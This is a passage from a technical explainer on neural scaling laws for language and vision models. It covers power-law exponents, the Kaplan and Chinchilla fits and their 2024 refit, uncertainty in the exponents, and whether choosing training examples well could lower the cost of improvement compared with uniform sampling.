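# Power-law scaling of AI performance with compute and data, and what uniform sampling means for the cost of improvement

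## What a power law says about the cost of improvement

Neural scaling laws are empirical relations between a neural network's performance and its size, the amount of training data and the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Researchers have measured them in translation, speech recognition, vision and language modelling. They are usually power laws with small exponents, which means that each further improvement requires a multiple of the resources used for the one before. Nearly all of these measurements come from networks trained on examples drawn at random from a fixed collection. Some researchers have therefore argued that this growing need for resources partly results from random sampling, and that networks trained on better-chosen examples could improve with fewer resources.

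### Training, loss and compute

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. N is the number of parameters. In training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures the error of its predictions and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. A language model trains on text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. D is the number of tokens, or images, in the training run.

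The loss, L, is the average prediction error on data the network has not seen. For language models it is the cross-entropy, in nats per token, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 percent on the right token, and a loss of 2 nats to about 13.5 percent. No model can reach zero, because several words may reasonably follow the same text. The lowest possible loss is called the loss floor, E, which *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) identifies with the entropy of natural text and estimates at 1.69 nats for its corpus. More resources can reduce only the excess loss, L − E.

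Compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual rule for estimating the compute needed to train a transformer, the standard architecture of language models. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about C = 6ND operations, so doubling both the model and the data quadruples the compute.

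### The cost of halving the excess loss

Let X be one of these resources, with the others in ample supply (or, where X is compute, with the budget split well between parameters and data). The power law is

L = E + A·X^-a

where A sets the height of the curve and the exponent a its steepness. Subtracting E and taking logarithms gives

log(L − E) = log A − a·log X

which is a straight line with slope −a. This is why scaling plots have logarithmic scales on both axes, and why E has to come off first: if it stays in, the line flattens as the loss nears the floor.

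To halve the excess loss one needs a new amount X′ such that A·X′^-a is half of A·X^-a. The height A cancels, so (X′/X)^a = 2, and

X′/X = 2^(1/a)

The factor by which compute or data must grow to halve the error also doesn't depend on the starting point. It is the same for the first halving and the tenth, although the tenth starts from a far larger amount.

| Exponent a | Resource needed to halve the excess loss | Excess loss left after a tenfold increase |
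|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 32% |
| 0.35 | about 7 times | 45% |
| 0.15 | about 100 times | 71% |
| 0.05 | about 1 million times | 89% |

Small differences in the exponent greatly change how much compute or data an improvement requires. Halving the error three times at a = 0.15 requires the same multiplicative increase as halving it once at a = 0.05.

The lower rows are the realistic ones. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), from the Chinese technology company Baidu, found data exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 across four kinds of task, where most earlier theory had predicted 0.5 or 1. The bottom row matches the compute exponent that Kaplan and colleagues reported for language. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord gets the same figure from their graph, where lowering the loss from 6 to 3 takes a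 million times the compute.

The factor of a million is the extra compute needed to halve the whole loss, because Kaplan and colleagues fitted their exponent of 0.05 without subtracting a floor. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) subtracts a floor first and gets a compute exponent of 1/6, at which halving the excess loss takes 64 times as much compute. The two exponents conflict much less than they seem to, because the value of an exponent depends on whether the fit included a floor. On a log-log plot of total loss L against compute, a curve with floor E and exponent a has a slope of a·(L − E)/L at any point. If a is 1/6 and the floor makes up two thirds of the loss, the apparent slope is about 0.056, close to Kaplan's 0.05.

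A power law also holds only over a limited range. Hestness and colleagues describe three regions. With very little data, a model does hardly better than guessing. With more data, its error follows the power law, and eventually the curve levels off at the floor. Zhao and Ren (2026) write in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that an exponent describes one family of models over the range used for the fit, and that a new data distribution or training method can change both the floor and the slope. Loss is also a technical measure, and Ord grants that a model's practical or financial value may grow much faster than its loss falls, so halving the loss can be worthwhile even when it is expensive.

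### A shifted curve and a steeper curve

A better training method can reduce the compute and data needed to reach a given error by a constant factor, or it can make the power law steeper, so that the savings grow as the target error falls. This difference is central to the debate about data selection.

It can shift the curve. Suppose a method makes every unit of compute worth m units under the old method. Then

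L = E + A·(mC)^-a = E + (A·m^-a)·C^-a

The method reduces the compute needed by the same factor m at every scale, which lowers the curve without changing its exponent, so the next halving still takes 2^(1/a) times as much compute. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in which a "compute multiplier" of 2 cuts the cost of scoring 40 percent on a coding task from $10 million to $5 million, and the cost of scoring 60 percent from $100 million to $50 million. The higher score still costs ten times as much as the lower one. At a = 0.15, a multiplier of 2 lowers the excess loss on a given compute budget by only about 10 percent.

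Or it can make the curve steeper, by raising the exponent from a to some larger a′. Suppose the old and the new method do equally well at a budget C0. At a larger budget C, the old method then needs

(C/C0)^(a′/a − 1)

times the compute of the new one to reach the same loss. Going from 0.15 to 0.20, the saving is tenfold at a thousand times C0 and a hundredfold at a million times C0. Each halving now costs a factor of 32 instead of about 100.

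Distinguishing a shift from a steeper curve requires measuring the compute multiplier at several scales. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, do this for changes to the architecture of language models. Making a standard transformer deeper relative to its width gave a multiplier near 1.08 at every scale measured, which indicates a pure shift. Another of their designs also adds layers partway through training, and its multiplier rose from 1.30 at 10^18 operations to 1.55 at 10^20, which indicates a steeper curve. A comparison at a single scale cannot separate these cases, and its ranking of two methods may not hold at other scales. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a review of how error falls with training data, stress that curves can cross, so that the method that is worse on small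 samples is better on large ones.

A steeper power law does not necessarily reduce the compute needed by much. On a second body of text, Chen and colleagues project that the growing model's multiplier will rise from 1.6 at 10^20 operations to 2.7 at 10^25. That is less than a doubling over five orders of magnitude, and it implies an exponent only about 5 percent larger than the old one. A constant threefold reduction in compute would save more throughout that range. A better exponent matters most when the change is large or the extrapolation is very long.

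Researchers disagree about whether anything in ordinary practice changes the exponent. Hestness and colleagues found that better architectures and optimizers lowered the error without changing the exponent. Ord says much the same of algorithmic progress in general: a year of it divides the compute needed by about three, but the compute needed still rises steeply with quality. Liu and Gore go further and argue that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models, so that data and architecture affect only the coefficients. Chen and colleagues, however, found evidence that changing the architecture can improve the exponent. They suggest that earlier work missed such effects because it reused the old architecture's settings for the new one. When they did this in one of their own tests, the improvement disappeared.

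Forecasts also depend on whether better methods shift the scaling curve or steepen it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that if they only shift it, the gain in capability at a fixed budget is the same for small and large budgets, whereas a steeper curve would favour whoever has the most compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the compute multiplier as a function of scale, f(C). If the multiplier is treated as a single number, an old improvement whose multiplier rises with scale can look like a series of new ones as budgets grow.

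### What "uniform" means

Uniform sampling means drawing every example in a corpus with equal probability. In practice, engineers shuffle the corpus and run through it, so a sentence the model already predicts almost perfectly is as likely to come next as one it predicts badly.

Researchers usually measure scaling laws on randomly sampled data. Viering and Loog define a learning curve as the expected error after training on n independent draws from one distribution. Hestness and colleagues shuffled each dataset at random and divided it into subsets, starting at 0.1 percent of the whole and roughly doubling in size, so that each subset would resemble the full dataset. If they had put the most useful examples in the small subsets, they would have measured a different curve.

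Sampling is uniform only relative to a corpus, and people choose what goes into the corpus. Kaplan and colleagues trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only those whose links had earned at least 3 "karma", the forum's measure of approval. Hoffmann and colleagues mixed six sources in fixed proportions. Wikipedia supplied 1 percent of the training text, so their largest run went through it 3.4 times. Code from GitHub supplied 4 percent, but it took up about three thousand times as much disk space as Wikipedia, so the run covered only 13 percent of it. A given Wikipedia article therefore came up about 26 times as often as a given code file.

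So the familiar scaling laws already include a good deal of data selection, done by crude rules before training began. They don't include selecting individual examples according to what a model still has to learn. The baseline therefore matters in every experiment that compares selected data with uniformly sampled data. A method may save a lot compared with training on a raw web crawl, but almost nothing compared with training on a carefully cleaned corpus.

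### Less data or less compute

Two different savings go under the name of efficiency. Data efficiency is reaching the same performance with fewer training examples. Compute efficiency is reaching it with less total compute, the cost of selecting the data included. They often go together, but they can also move in opposite directions, as the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their language models shows:

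L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Their model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. A model four times as large, with 280 billion parameters, would reach the same loss after about 0.75 trillion tokens. It needs 47 percent less data. Since C = 6ND, it also needs 2.1 times the compute. Anyone short of text would call the larger model an improvement, and anyone short of processors would call it a waste. (Later researchers have refitted the constants, so the exact ratios are soft; the direction of the trade is not in doubt.)

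Whether saving compute or saving data matters more depends on which is scarcer. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, note that the classical laws assume unlimited fresh text, and they separate training limited by compute from training limited by data. Training is increasingly limited by data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the stock of web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while the compute used to train language models grows fourfold. They estimate that with unlimited compute, their best method needs about a fifth as much data as a standard one.

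With data selection, a model trains on fewer examples than the method has to examine. Suppose a method discards half of the examples it draws and reaches the target after training on half as many examples as uniform sampling would need. It has still drawn as many examples from the raw pool as uniform training would have, and it has had to score all of them. The method saves training steps, but it saves compute overall only if scoring uses less compute than those steps would have. It doesn't help someone who is running out of text.

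### The argument for choosing examples

*Bad Students Make Great Teachers* (Evans, Pathak and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper on training vision models, opens with the best-known short statement of the hope that selecting training data could lower the cost of improvement. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) had already made the case at greater length. The argument has four steps, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

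1. Exponents are small, so further gains are expensive. Sorscher and colleagues give the example of cutting an error rate from 3 to 2 percent, which might take ten times the data. Scaling experiments test this directly, by training many models of different sizes and fitting the curve.
2. Researchers measured these exponents under uniform sampling. One checks this by reading how each experiment drew its data, and the filtering and mixing described above are the main qualification.
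3. Many uniformly drawn examples teach the model little, because it has already learned what they contain. Theory can test this by deriving the exponent from assumptions about the data and the sampling. Pruning experiments can test it by throwing examples away and seeing whether the trained model gets worse.
4. Training on better-chosen examples could therefore reach the same performance at lower cost. Only controlled comparisons settle this: the same model, the same raw pool, chosen against uniform data, with the scoring cost on the bill. To learn whether the exponent changes, one has to repeat the comparison at several scales.

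Little in the first two steps is controversial. The argument is weakest in moving from the second step to the third. Every measurement used uniform sampling, but that does not show that uniform sampling causes the small exponent, and theorists disagree about the cause. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives the data exponent from how often rare patterns appear in independent draws, so a different sampling method might well change it. Liu and Gore attribute the slow decline in loss to the softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, and to the way training approaches sharply peaked predictions. On their account, a model improves slowly even on excellent data. Choosing examples could still lower the coefficient, saving a constant factor, but it would not change the factor by which resources must grow to halve the loss again.

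In the last step, "lower cost" may mean fewer training examples or less compute. Evans and colleagues report that their method needs 46 to 51 percent fewer training updates than uniform sampling and up to 25 percent less total computation. Even cutting compute in half would be a small saving compared with the roughly 100-fold increase needed to halve the excess loss at a = 0.15. Sorscher and colleagues ask whether good selection could save much more by replacing the power law with an exponential one, so that going from 3 to 2 percent error would require adding a few well-chosen examples instead of using ten times as many random ones.

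## Scaling experiments on language models

The exponents behind these cost estimates come from scaling experiments. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, measure each model's loss on text it has not seen, and fit a formula to the results. They extrapolate the formula to models much larger than any they trained. Laboratories want these forecasts because they can usually afford to train their largest model only once and must choose its size and training length beforehand.

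Each experiment varies only the scale and keeps the recipe fixed, including the corpus, the architecture, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) and the method of drawing examples. The exponent therefore describes how that one recipe improves with scale.

### Exponents in different tasks

Hestness and colleagues used about 50 years of GPU time to measure learning curves in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each size of training set they searched for the model size with the lowest error, so that a badly sized model would not distort the curve. The exponents varied widely. The last column of the table assumes that the power law continues with no lower limit on error.

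| Task and error measure | Data exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | about 39,000 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Translation, wrong tokens | 0.128 | about 220 times |
| Speech recognition, wrong characters | 0.299 | about 10 times |
| Image classification, first guess wrong | 0.309 | about 9 times |
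| Image classification, first five guesses all wrong | 0.488 | about 4 times |

The two image rows come from the same models and images. Counting an answer as correct when it appears among the first five guesses raises the exponent from 0.309 to 0.488, so an exponent depends on the error measure as well as on the task.

Architecture had much less effect on the exponent. Two kinds of recurrent network, the standard design for text before the transformer, had word-level exponents within about 1 percent of each other. The exponents of two quite different speech recognizers were just as close. For character models, switching to the optimizer Adam lowered the error by about 5 percent and left the exponent almost unchanged. At an exponent of 0.094, getting the same reduction from more data would take about 1.7 times as much, so the benefit is useful but remains a constant factor as the dataset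 grows.

The translation experiments also showed how much the choice of formula affects the exponent. Hestness and colleagues obtained exponents of 0.30 and 0.36 for two model sizes when they kept the size fixed and fitted a power law plus a constant, but 0.128 when they let the model grow with the data and fitted a power law alone. The constant in the fixed-size fits is the error that remains once a model has run out of capacity, so the exponent describes only how the error above that constant falls as data increases.

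### Power laws without a floor

Kaplan and colleagues carried out the first large study of transformers. Their corpus, WebText2, contained 20.3 million documents. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and fitted a separate power law for each resource when it alone was scarce:

L = (8.8×10^13/N)^0.076

L = (5.4×10^13/D)^0.095

L = (3.1×10^8/C)^0.050

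Here C is in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64×10^19 operations. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5 percent, doubling the data by about 6 percent, and doubling the compute by about 3 percent.

Of the three exponents, the one for data matters most for the debate on sampling but has the narrowest support. Kaplan and colleagues report that the trend held over eight orders of magnitude in compute, six in parameters, and only a little over two in data. To measure the data law, they trained one large model on subsets of the corpus and stopped each run when its loss on unseen text no longer fell. Their joint formula for model size and data fitted well except at the smallest subset, about 20 million tokens.

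The scaling pattern was regular within the range of the experiment. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. As models trained only on WebText2 got larger, their loss on Wikipedia and books fell with nearly the same exponent as their loss on WebText2, but stayed higher by a roughly constant amount.

None of the three laws includes a minimum loss. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss had to level off somewhere, because text is not perfectly predictable, but they saw no sign of this in their data. They also noticed that their laws contradicted each other if extended far enough. They estimated that a growing compute budget C should go mostly to larger models, with data growing only as about C^0.27. With data growing that slowly, the data law allows the loss to fall only as about C^-0.03, whereas the compute law predicts a fall of C^-0.05.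 The two curves cross at roughly 10^4 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.7 nats, and at least one of the laws must fail by then. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing many orders of magnitude beyond their models, but two years later DeepMind's Chinchilla used about two thirds of that much compute.

### The Chinchilla law and the compute exponent

Hoffmann and colleagues, who built Chinchilla, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted one formula to the final losses. With its exponents to three decimals, it is

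L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.339 + 410.7/D^0.285

The first term is the floor, which is the loss of a perfect predictor. The second is the extra loss from having only N parameters, however well the model is trained. The third is the extra loss from training on a finite sample and passing over it only once.

The formula has exponents for parameters and data but none for compute. To find one, suppose that the budget C is fixed. Since C = 6ND, a larger model leaves fewer tokens, D = C/(6N). Writing A for 406.4 and B for 410.7, the excess loss becomes a function of N alone:

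L − E = A·N^-a_N + B·(6N/C)^a_D

If N is too small, the first term is large. If N is too large, the model sees too little text and the second term is large. At the best N the derivative is zero, which gives

a_N·A·N^-a_N = a_D·B·D^-a_D

The two terms therefore keep a fixed ratio at every budget. Solving for N and D gives

N ∝ C^(a_D/(a_N + a_D)) and D ∝ C^(a_N/(a_N + a_D))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Because both terms shrink at the same rate, the whole excess loss is proportional to N^-a_N, and substituting for N gives the compute exponent:

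a_C = a_N·a_D/(a_N + a_D)

Equivalently, 1/a_C = 1/a_N + 1/a_D, which gives a compute exponent of 0.155 with the exponents above. Halving the excess loss requires enough additional parameters to halve the second term and enough additional data to halve the third. These increases are 7.7-fold and 11.4-fold, so compute must grow by their product, about 88-fold.

The parameter term limits what better data could do. Suppose that choosing examples well made the data term fall arbitrarily fast but left the parameter term unchanged. Halving the excess loss would still require 7.7 times as many parameters, and so at least 7.7 times the compute. That is far less than 88 times, but loss would still follow a power law in compute. To avoid the power law, selection would also have to reduce the number of parameters a model needs.

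### Why the advice on model size changed

The two groups gave different advice on how to use more compute. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model about 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind had trained Gopher, with 280 billion, on about 300 billion tokens each, in line with Kaplan and colleagues' advice.

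Hoffmann and colleagues based their recommendation on three estimates of how the best model size grows with the compute budget C. First, they trained each model size for four different lengths and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each budget, which gave C^0.50. Second, they fixed nine budgets between 6×10^18 and 3×10^21 operations, trained many model sizes at each and found the size that minimized loss, which gave C^0.49. Third, the fitted formula gave C^0.46.

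Chinchilla was trained to test the recommendation to use smaller models and more data. It used the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0 percent for Gopher. Some of the gain came from a better optimizer. In a cleaner test at 10^21 operations, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to the newly recommended size, beat one with 4.7 billion, close to the size implied by the earlier law.

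Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Training usually ends with smaller and smaller adjustments, which lower the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for all their models and measured losses partway through, before that final improvement. Short runs on little data therefore looked worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

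Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler cause, which is that Kaplan and colleagues had left the embeddings out of the parameter count N. The embeddings are mainly a table that turns each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers. In a large model the table is a negligible share of the parameters, but in a model of 20 million parameters it is about half. Leaving it out makes the smallest models look much smaller than they are, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does.

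To check this, Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from the Chinchilla law for models in the size range that Kaplan and colleagues had studied, and counted parameters the same way. The best model size then grew as C^0.74 or C^0.78, depending on which published constants they used, close to Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.73. They also trained five real models with up to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. Changing the learning-rate schedules had a small effect, in the opposite direction to the one Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested.

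In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) reproduced the same gap with two-layer transformers without changing the schedule. They say schedules may matter more in deeper models. The original disagreement influenced how laboratories spent very large budgets, but it seems to have come mostly from a bookkeeping choice that mattered only in small models.

### The refit and the cost of halving

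The formula itself also had a mistake in it. Its recommended ratio of data to parameters did not match the one from the other two methods. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, set out to find the reason. They had no table of the original losses, so they recovered 245 runs from a published graph by reading the coordinates and colour of each point from the image file. They dropped five outliers, runs with very little data for their size, and fitted the same formula to the remaining 240:

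L = 1.82 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2085.4/D^0.366

The original paper rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the fitting program stopped before it reached the best values, because Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. The smaller numbers met the program's stopping condition too early. Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed this explanation.

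| | Original fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss floor E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Parameter exponent a_N | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Data exponent a_D | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Compute exponent a_C | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Parameters to halve the parameter term | 7.7 times | 7.3 times |
| Data to halve the data term | 11.4 times | 6.7 times |
| Compute to halve the excess loss | about 88 times | about 49 times |
| Best tokens per parameter, near Chinchilla's budget | about 70 | about 20 |

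The refit agrees with the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues actually used for Chinchilla. It also lowers the estimated compute needed for progress. Three successive halvings multiply the compute by about 116,000 on the refit, compared with about 680,000 on the original fit. Nearly all of the difference comes from the data exponent, and the models, corpus and sampling were the same for both fits.

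Neither figure is comparable to the million-fold increase implied by the 2020 compute exponent of 0.050, because that increase halves the whole loss. If there is a floor, the multiple of compute needed to halve the whole loss depends on the starting point, whereas a power law without a floor gives the same multiple for every halving. On the refit, going from 5 nats to 2.5 takes about 5,600 times the compute, and going from 4 to 2 takes about 1.1 million times. Going from 3.6 to 1.8 is impossible with any amount of compute, because 1.8 lies below the floor.

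The missing floor explains only part of the small exponent. Pearce and Song roughly reproduced the 2020 relation between compute and loss from the Chinchilla law, but only by omitting the floor, leaving out the embeddings, and restricting the fit to small models. They recommend that later studies count all parameters and include a floor.

### How reliable the exponents are

Including a floor improves the fit but makes the exponent harder to determine. Researchers don't observe the floor directly but infer it from the bend in the curve, and a higher floor with a steeper exponent can match the same points. For Chinchilla, the original formula gives a loss of 1.92 nats and the refit gives 1.97, a difference of less than 3 percent. But the excess loss, which is the part that more training could remove, is 0.23 nats in the original and 0.16 in the refit, a difference of almost a third.

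Omitting the floor from the fit is worse. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the losses of six models from Pythia, a public series trained on 300 billion tokens, with and without a floor. Leaving it out cut the parameter exponent nearly in half and made the squared error of the fit almost ten times as large.

Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of about 0.02 for each of the two exponents in their refit. If both estimates were too high by that much, halving the excess loss would take about 62 times the compute, and if both were too low by that much, it would take about 40 times. This range covers only random variation in the data and assumes that the formula has the right shape.

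That assumption is doubtful. Barkeshli and colleagues reanalysed the same recovered Chinchilla runs with a small neural network in place of the formula. The network predicted held-out runs with roughly half the formula's squared error and gave a compute exponent of 0.16, which means that halving the excess loss takes about 76 times the compute. They also fitted a separate data curve for each model size and found exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. The single data exponent in the Chinchilla law is therefore an average over models that respond to data quite differently.

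How best to divide a compute budget between model size and data is better established than how much compute and data improvement requires. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the best model size grows with compute C as C^a, with an implausibly narrow interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs. In 2026 Sun and Xiao, in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, checked the interval with a more exact method of reading data from graphs. They recovered 115 runs and obtained an interval around 0.50 that was about 0.045 wide, more than forty times the published width.

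An interval of that width still supports the advice to increase model size and data together, but it constrains the compute exponent, a_C, much less. The growth rate of the best model size is a_D/(a_N + a_D), so an error that changes both exponents by the same proportion cancels out there but not in a_C. If both exponents in the refit were 20 percent too high, the best division of compute between model size and data would stay the same, but halving the excess loss would take about 106 times the compute instead of 49.

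Newer experiments have the same problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data, runs from the development of Meta's Llama 3, and runs from Delphi, a 2026 project presented as extrapolating 300 times past its fit. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to each set by the usual method, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. They extrapolated all the fits to 300 times the largest compute in the set. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

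Part of that spread comes from curve-fitting programs that fail to find the best fit. On the measure these programs try to minimize, the usual fits were between 2 and 180 percent worse than the best possible one. But better optimization does not always remove the ambiguity. On an artificial data set, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits within 1 percent of the best that still differed by a factor of about 75. A large run can land close to its forecast without settling which curve is right, since many other curves may pass near the same point.

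Exponents from different papers cannot be compared to test whether a training method changes the exponent, because the estimates are too noisy. Reanalysing a single data set moved the compute exponent from 0.155 to 0.178, a change of 15 percent. The growing model of Chen and colleagues implied an exponent only about 5 percent larger than the standard one, a difference too small to detect amid that noise. A paired experiment, which measures the compute multiplier at several scales, is much more sensitive because it does not require estimating the floor.

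### What changes with the recipe

Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their fixed-budget experiment on C4, a collection of filtered web text, and on computer code from GitHub. The best model size grew as C^0.50 on C4 and as C^0.53 on code, close to the exponent of 0.49 they found for their main data mixture. They concluded that the result does not depend on the data set as long as training makes no more than one pass through it.

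The best ratio of training tokens to parameters also depends on the type of model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes a scaling experiment on models that fill in missing tokens over several passes rather than predicting text strictly from left to right. For a budget of 1.1×10^23 operations, its extrapolated optimum is 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens, or 80 tokens per parameter. The usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter would give a model twice as large, trained on half as much text.

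Training on a different kind of data can instead favor increasing model size faster than the number of tokens. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) covers models that learn from molecules written as strings of characters. As training compute rose from 3×10^15 to 10^19 operations, the best model size grew from about 2.5 million to 700 million parameters, a factor of 280, while the number of tokens implied by C = 6ND grew only about 12-fold. Even so, training every model on 20 tokens per parameter kept the loss within 1 percent of the fitted optimum throughout that range. Loss rises only slightly even when model size is well away from the optimum, which makes the exact optimum hard to locate.

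Data quality may also matter. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues in which the best split of the compute budget shifted towards larger models and fewer tokens when the text was higher quality. This fits the idea that models learn more per token from better examples, but the best split can shift without any change in the compute exponent.

The experiments also don't explain why the loss follows a power law. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws. Hoffmann and colleagues gave reasons for the shape of their formula. They compared its data term with the rate at which error falls in standard theories of learning from a stream of random examples, where an exponent of 1/2 is attainable. They measured an exponent of 0.285, and the refit raises it only to 0.366. Halving the data term would take 4 times the data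 at an exponent of 1/2, compared with 11.4 times at 0.285 and 6.7 times at 0.366. They urged future work on models and training methods to raise the exponents, but their experiments could not show how.

These runs cannot show whether a different sampling method would have changed the exponent, because each experiment drew its examples in the same way at every scale. To test this, Hestness and colleagues proposed in 2017 measuring learning curves again with filtered and augmented data. They reasoned that a model would have to extract more information from each additional example to beat the power law, and that this might be difficult without changing the data set.

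## Scaling experiments on vision and image–text models

Experiments on images test scaling laws with different data and usually a different measure, the share of images a model misclassifies. These error rates also follow power laws, though the curves flatten at both ends. Researchers have also found that the scaling exponents of models trained on captioned images differ between training sets.

### Vision transformers on 3 billion images

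Evans and colleagues cite the scaling law for vision from *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021). A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Zhai and colleagues trained models with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion images from JFT-3B, a private Google collection with noisy labels in about 30,000 categories. Training compute ranged from less than one day on a single core of a Google AI chip to more than 10,000 core-days.

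They tested the models on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories, in two ways. In the 10-shot test, they froze the network and fitted a linear classifier to its outputs, using ten labelled pictures per category. In fine-tuning, they trained the whole network further on ImageNet.

Among the best models at each budget, error followed a power law over more than two orders of magnitude of compute. It flattened at both ends, much like the data curves of Hestness and colleagues, so the formula needs a floor, E, and a second constant, d:

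error = E + A·(C + d)^-a_C

The constant d accounts for the answers that even a model with almost no training gets right. The same functional form fitted models trained on 1 million to 13 million public images.

In the 10-shot results for a model with 1 billion parameters, further gains take increasing amounts of compute. For a fixed model, compute is proportional to the number of images seen, counting repeats. The last column is the slope from the row above on a log-log plot, without subtracting a floor.

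| Images seen | ImageNet error | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.6% | |
| 1.6 billion | 18.7% | 0.19 |
| 4.9 billion | 16.7% | 0.10 |
| 8.2 billion | 16.1% | 0.07 |
| 16.4 billion | 15.7% | 0.04 |
| 25.8 billion | 15.5% | 0.03 |

The first threefold increase in compute removed 4.9 percentage points of error, and the last removed 0.6. At the slope in the bottom row, halving the error would take more than a million times the compute. A power law with an exponent of about 0.7 and an error floor of about 15 percent fits all six results to within 0.1 points. The error above that floor therefore falls quickly, but little of it is left, and lowering the floor requires a larger model.

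Fine-tuned models show similar diminishing returns. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters reached 90.2 percent accuracy after 210,000 core-hours of training, and one with nearly 2 billion reached 90.45 percent after more than 500,000. About 2.4 times the compute cut the error rate by a quarter of a percentage point, or about one error in forty. A power law with an exponent of 0.15 and no floor on the error would have removed about one error in eight.

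### Why classification error differs from cross-entropy

Some of this flattening comes from how performance is measured. Cross-entropy depends on the probability a model assigns to the right answer, while classification error depends only on whether that answer ranks first. If the probability of the right category rises from 60 to 99 percent, the loss on that image falls from 0.51 to 0.01 nats, but the error does not change. In a choice between two categories, a rise from 45 to 55 percent lowers the loss less, from 0.80 to 0.60 nats, but corrects a wrong answer.

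Error also has a ceiling, because random guessing among 1,000 equally common categories is wrong 99.9 percent of the time. Error therefore levels off as compute shrinks, whereas a pure power law would keep rising. Zhai and colleagues note that an earlier study of generative models did not show this flattening. They suggest that its smallest models were already too large to show it, or that cross-entropy levels off only at worse performance.

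Loss and error rate also have different floors. Suppose that annotators would label an ambiguous picture "cup" 70 percent of the time and "mug" 30 percent. A perfect model would have a loss of 0.61 nats on it, the entropy of the labels, and an error rate of 30 percent. ImageNet's labels seem to set part of the floor. On the original labels, the largest model of Zhai and colleagues reached 90.45 percent accuracy, compared with 88.55 percent for an earlier, smaller model. On ReaL, a relabelled version of the test, the gap was only 90.81 to 90.72 percent.

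These models are trained on one dataset and tested on another. Smith and colleagues found that the model with the lowest loss on held-out JFT images did not always have the highest ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning. Part of the ImageNet floor may therefore come from the mismatch between the two datasets, and training on more images from the same source would not remove that part.

### Model size, shape and architecture

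Zhai and colleagues found that small models hardly benefited from more data. The best 10-shot error of a model with 5.5 million parameters stayed near 48 percent whether the training set had 30 million, 300 million or 3 billion images. For a model with 303 million parameters, the error fell from 27.8 percent to 20.5 percent and then 18.5 percent as the training set grew through the same sizes.

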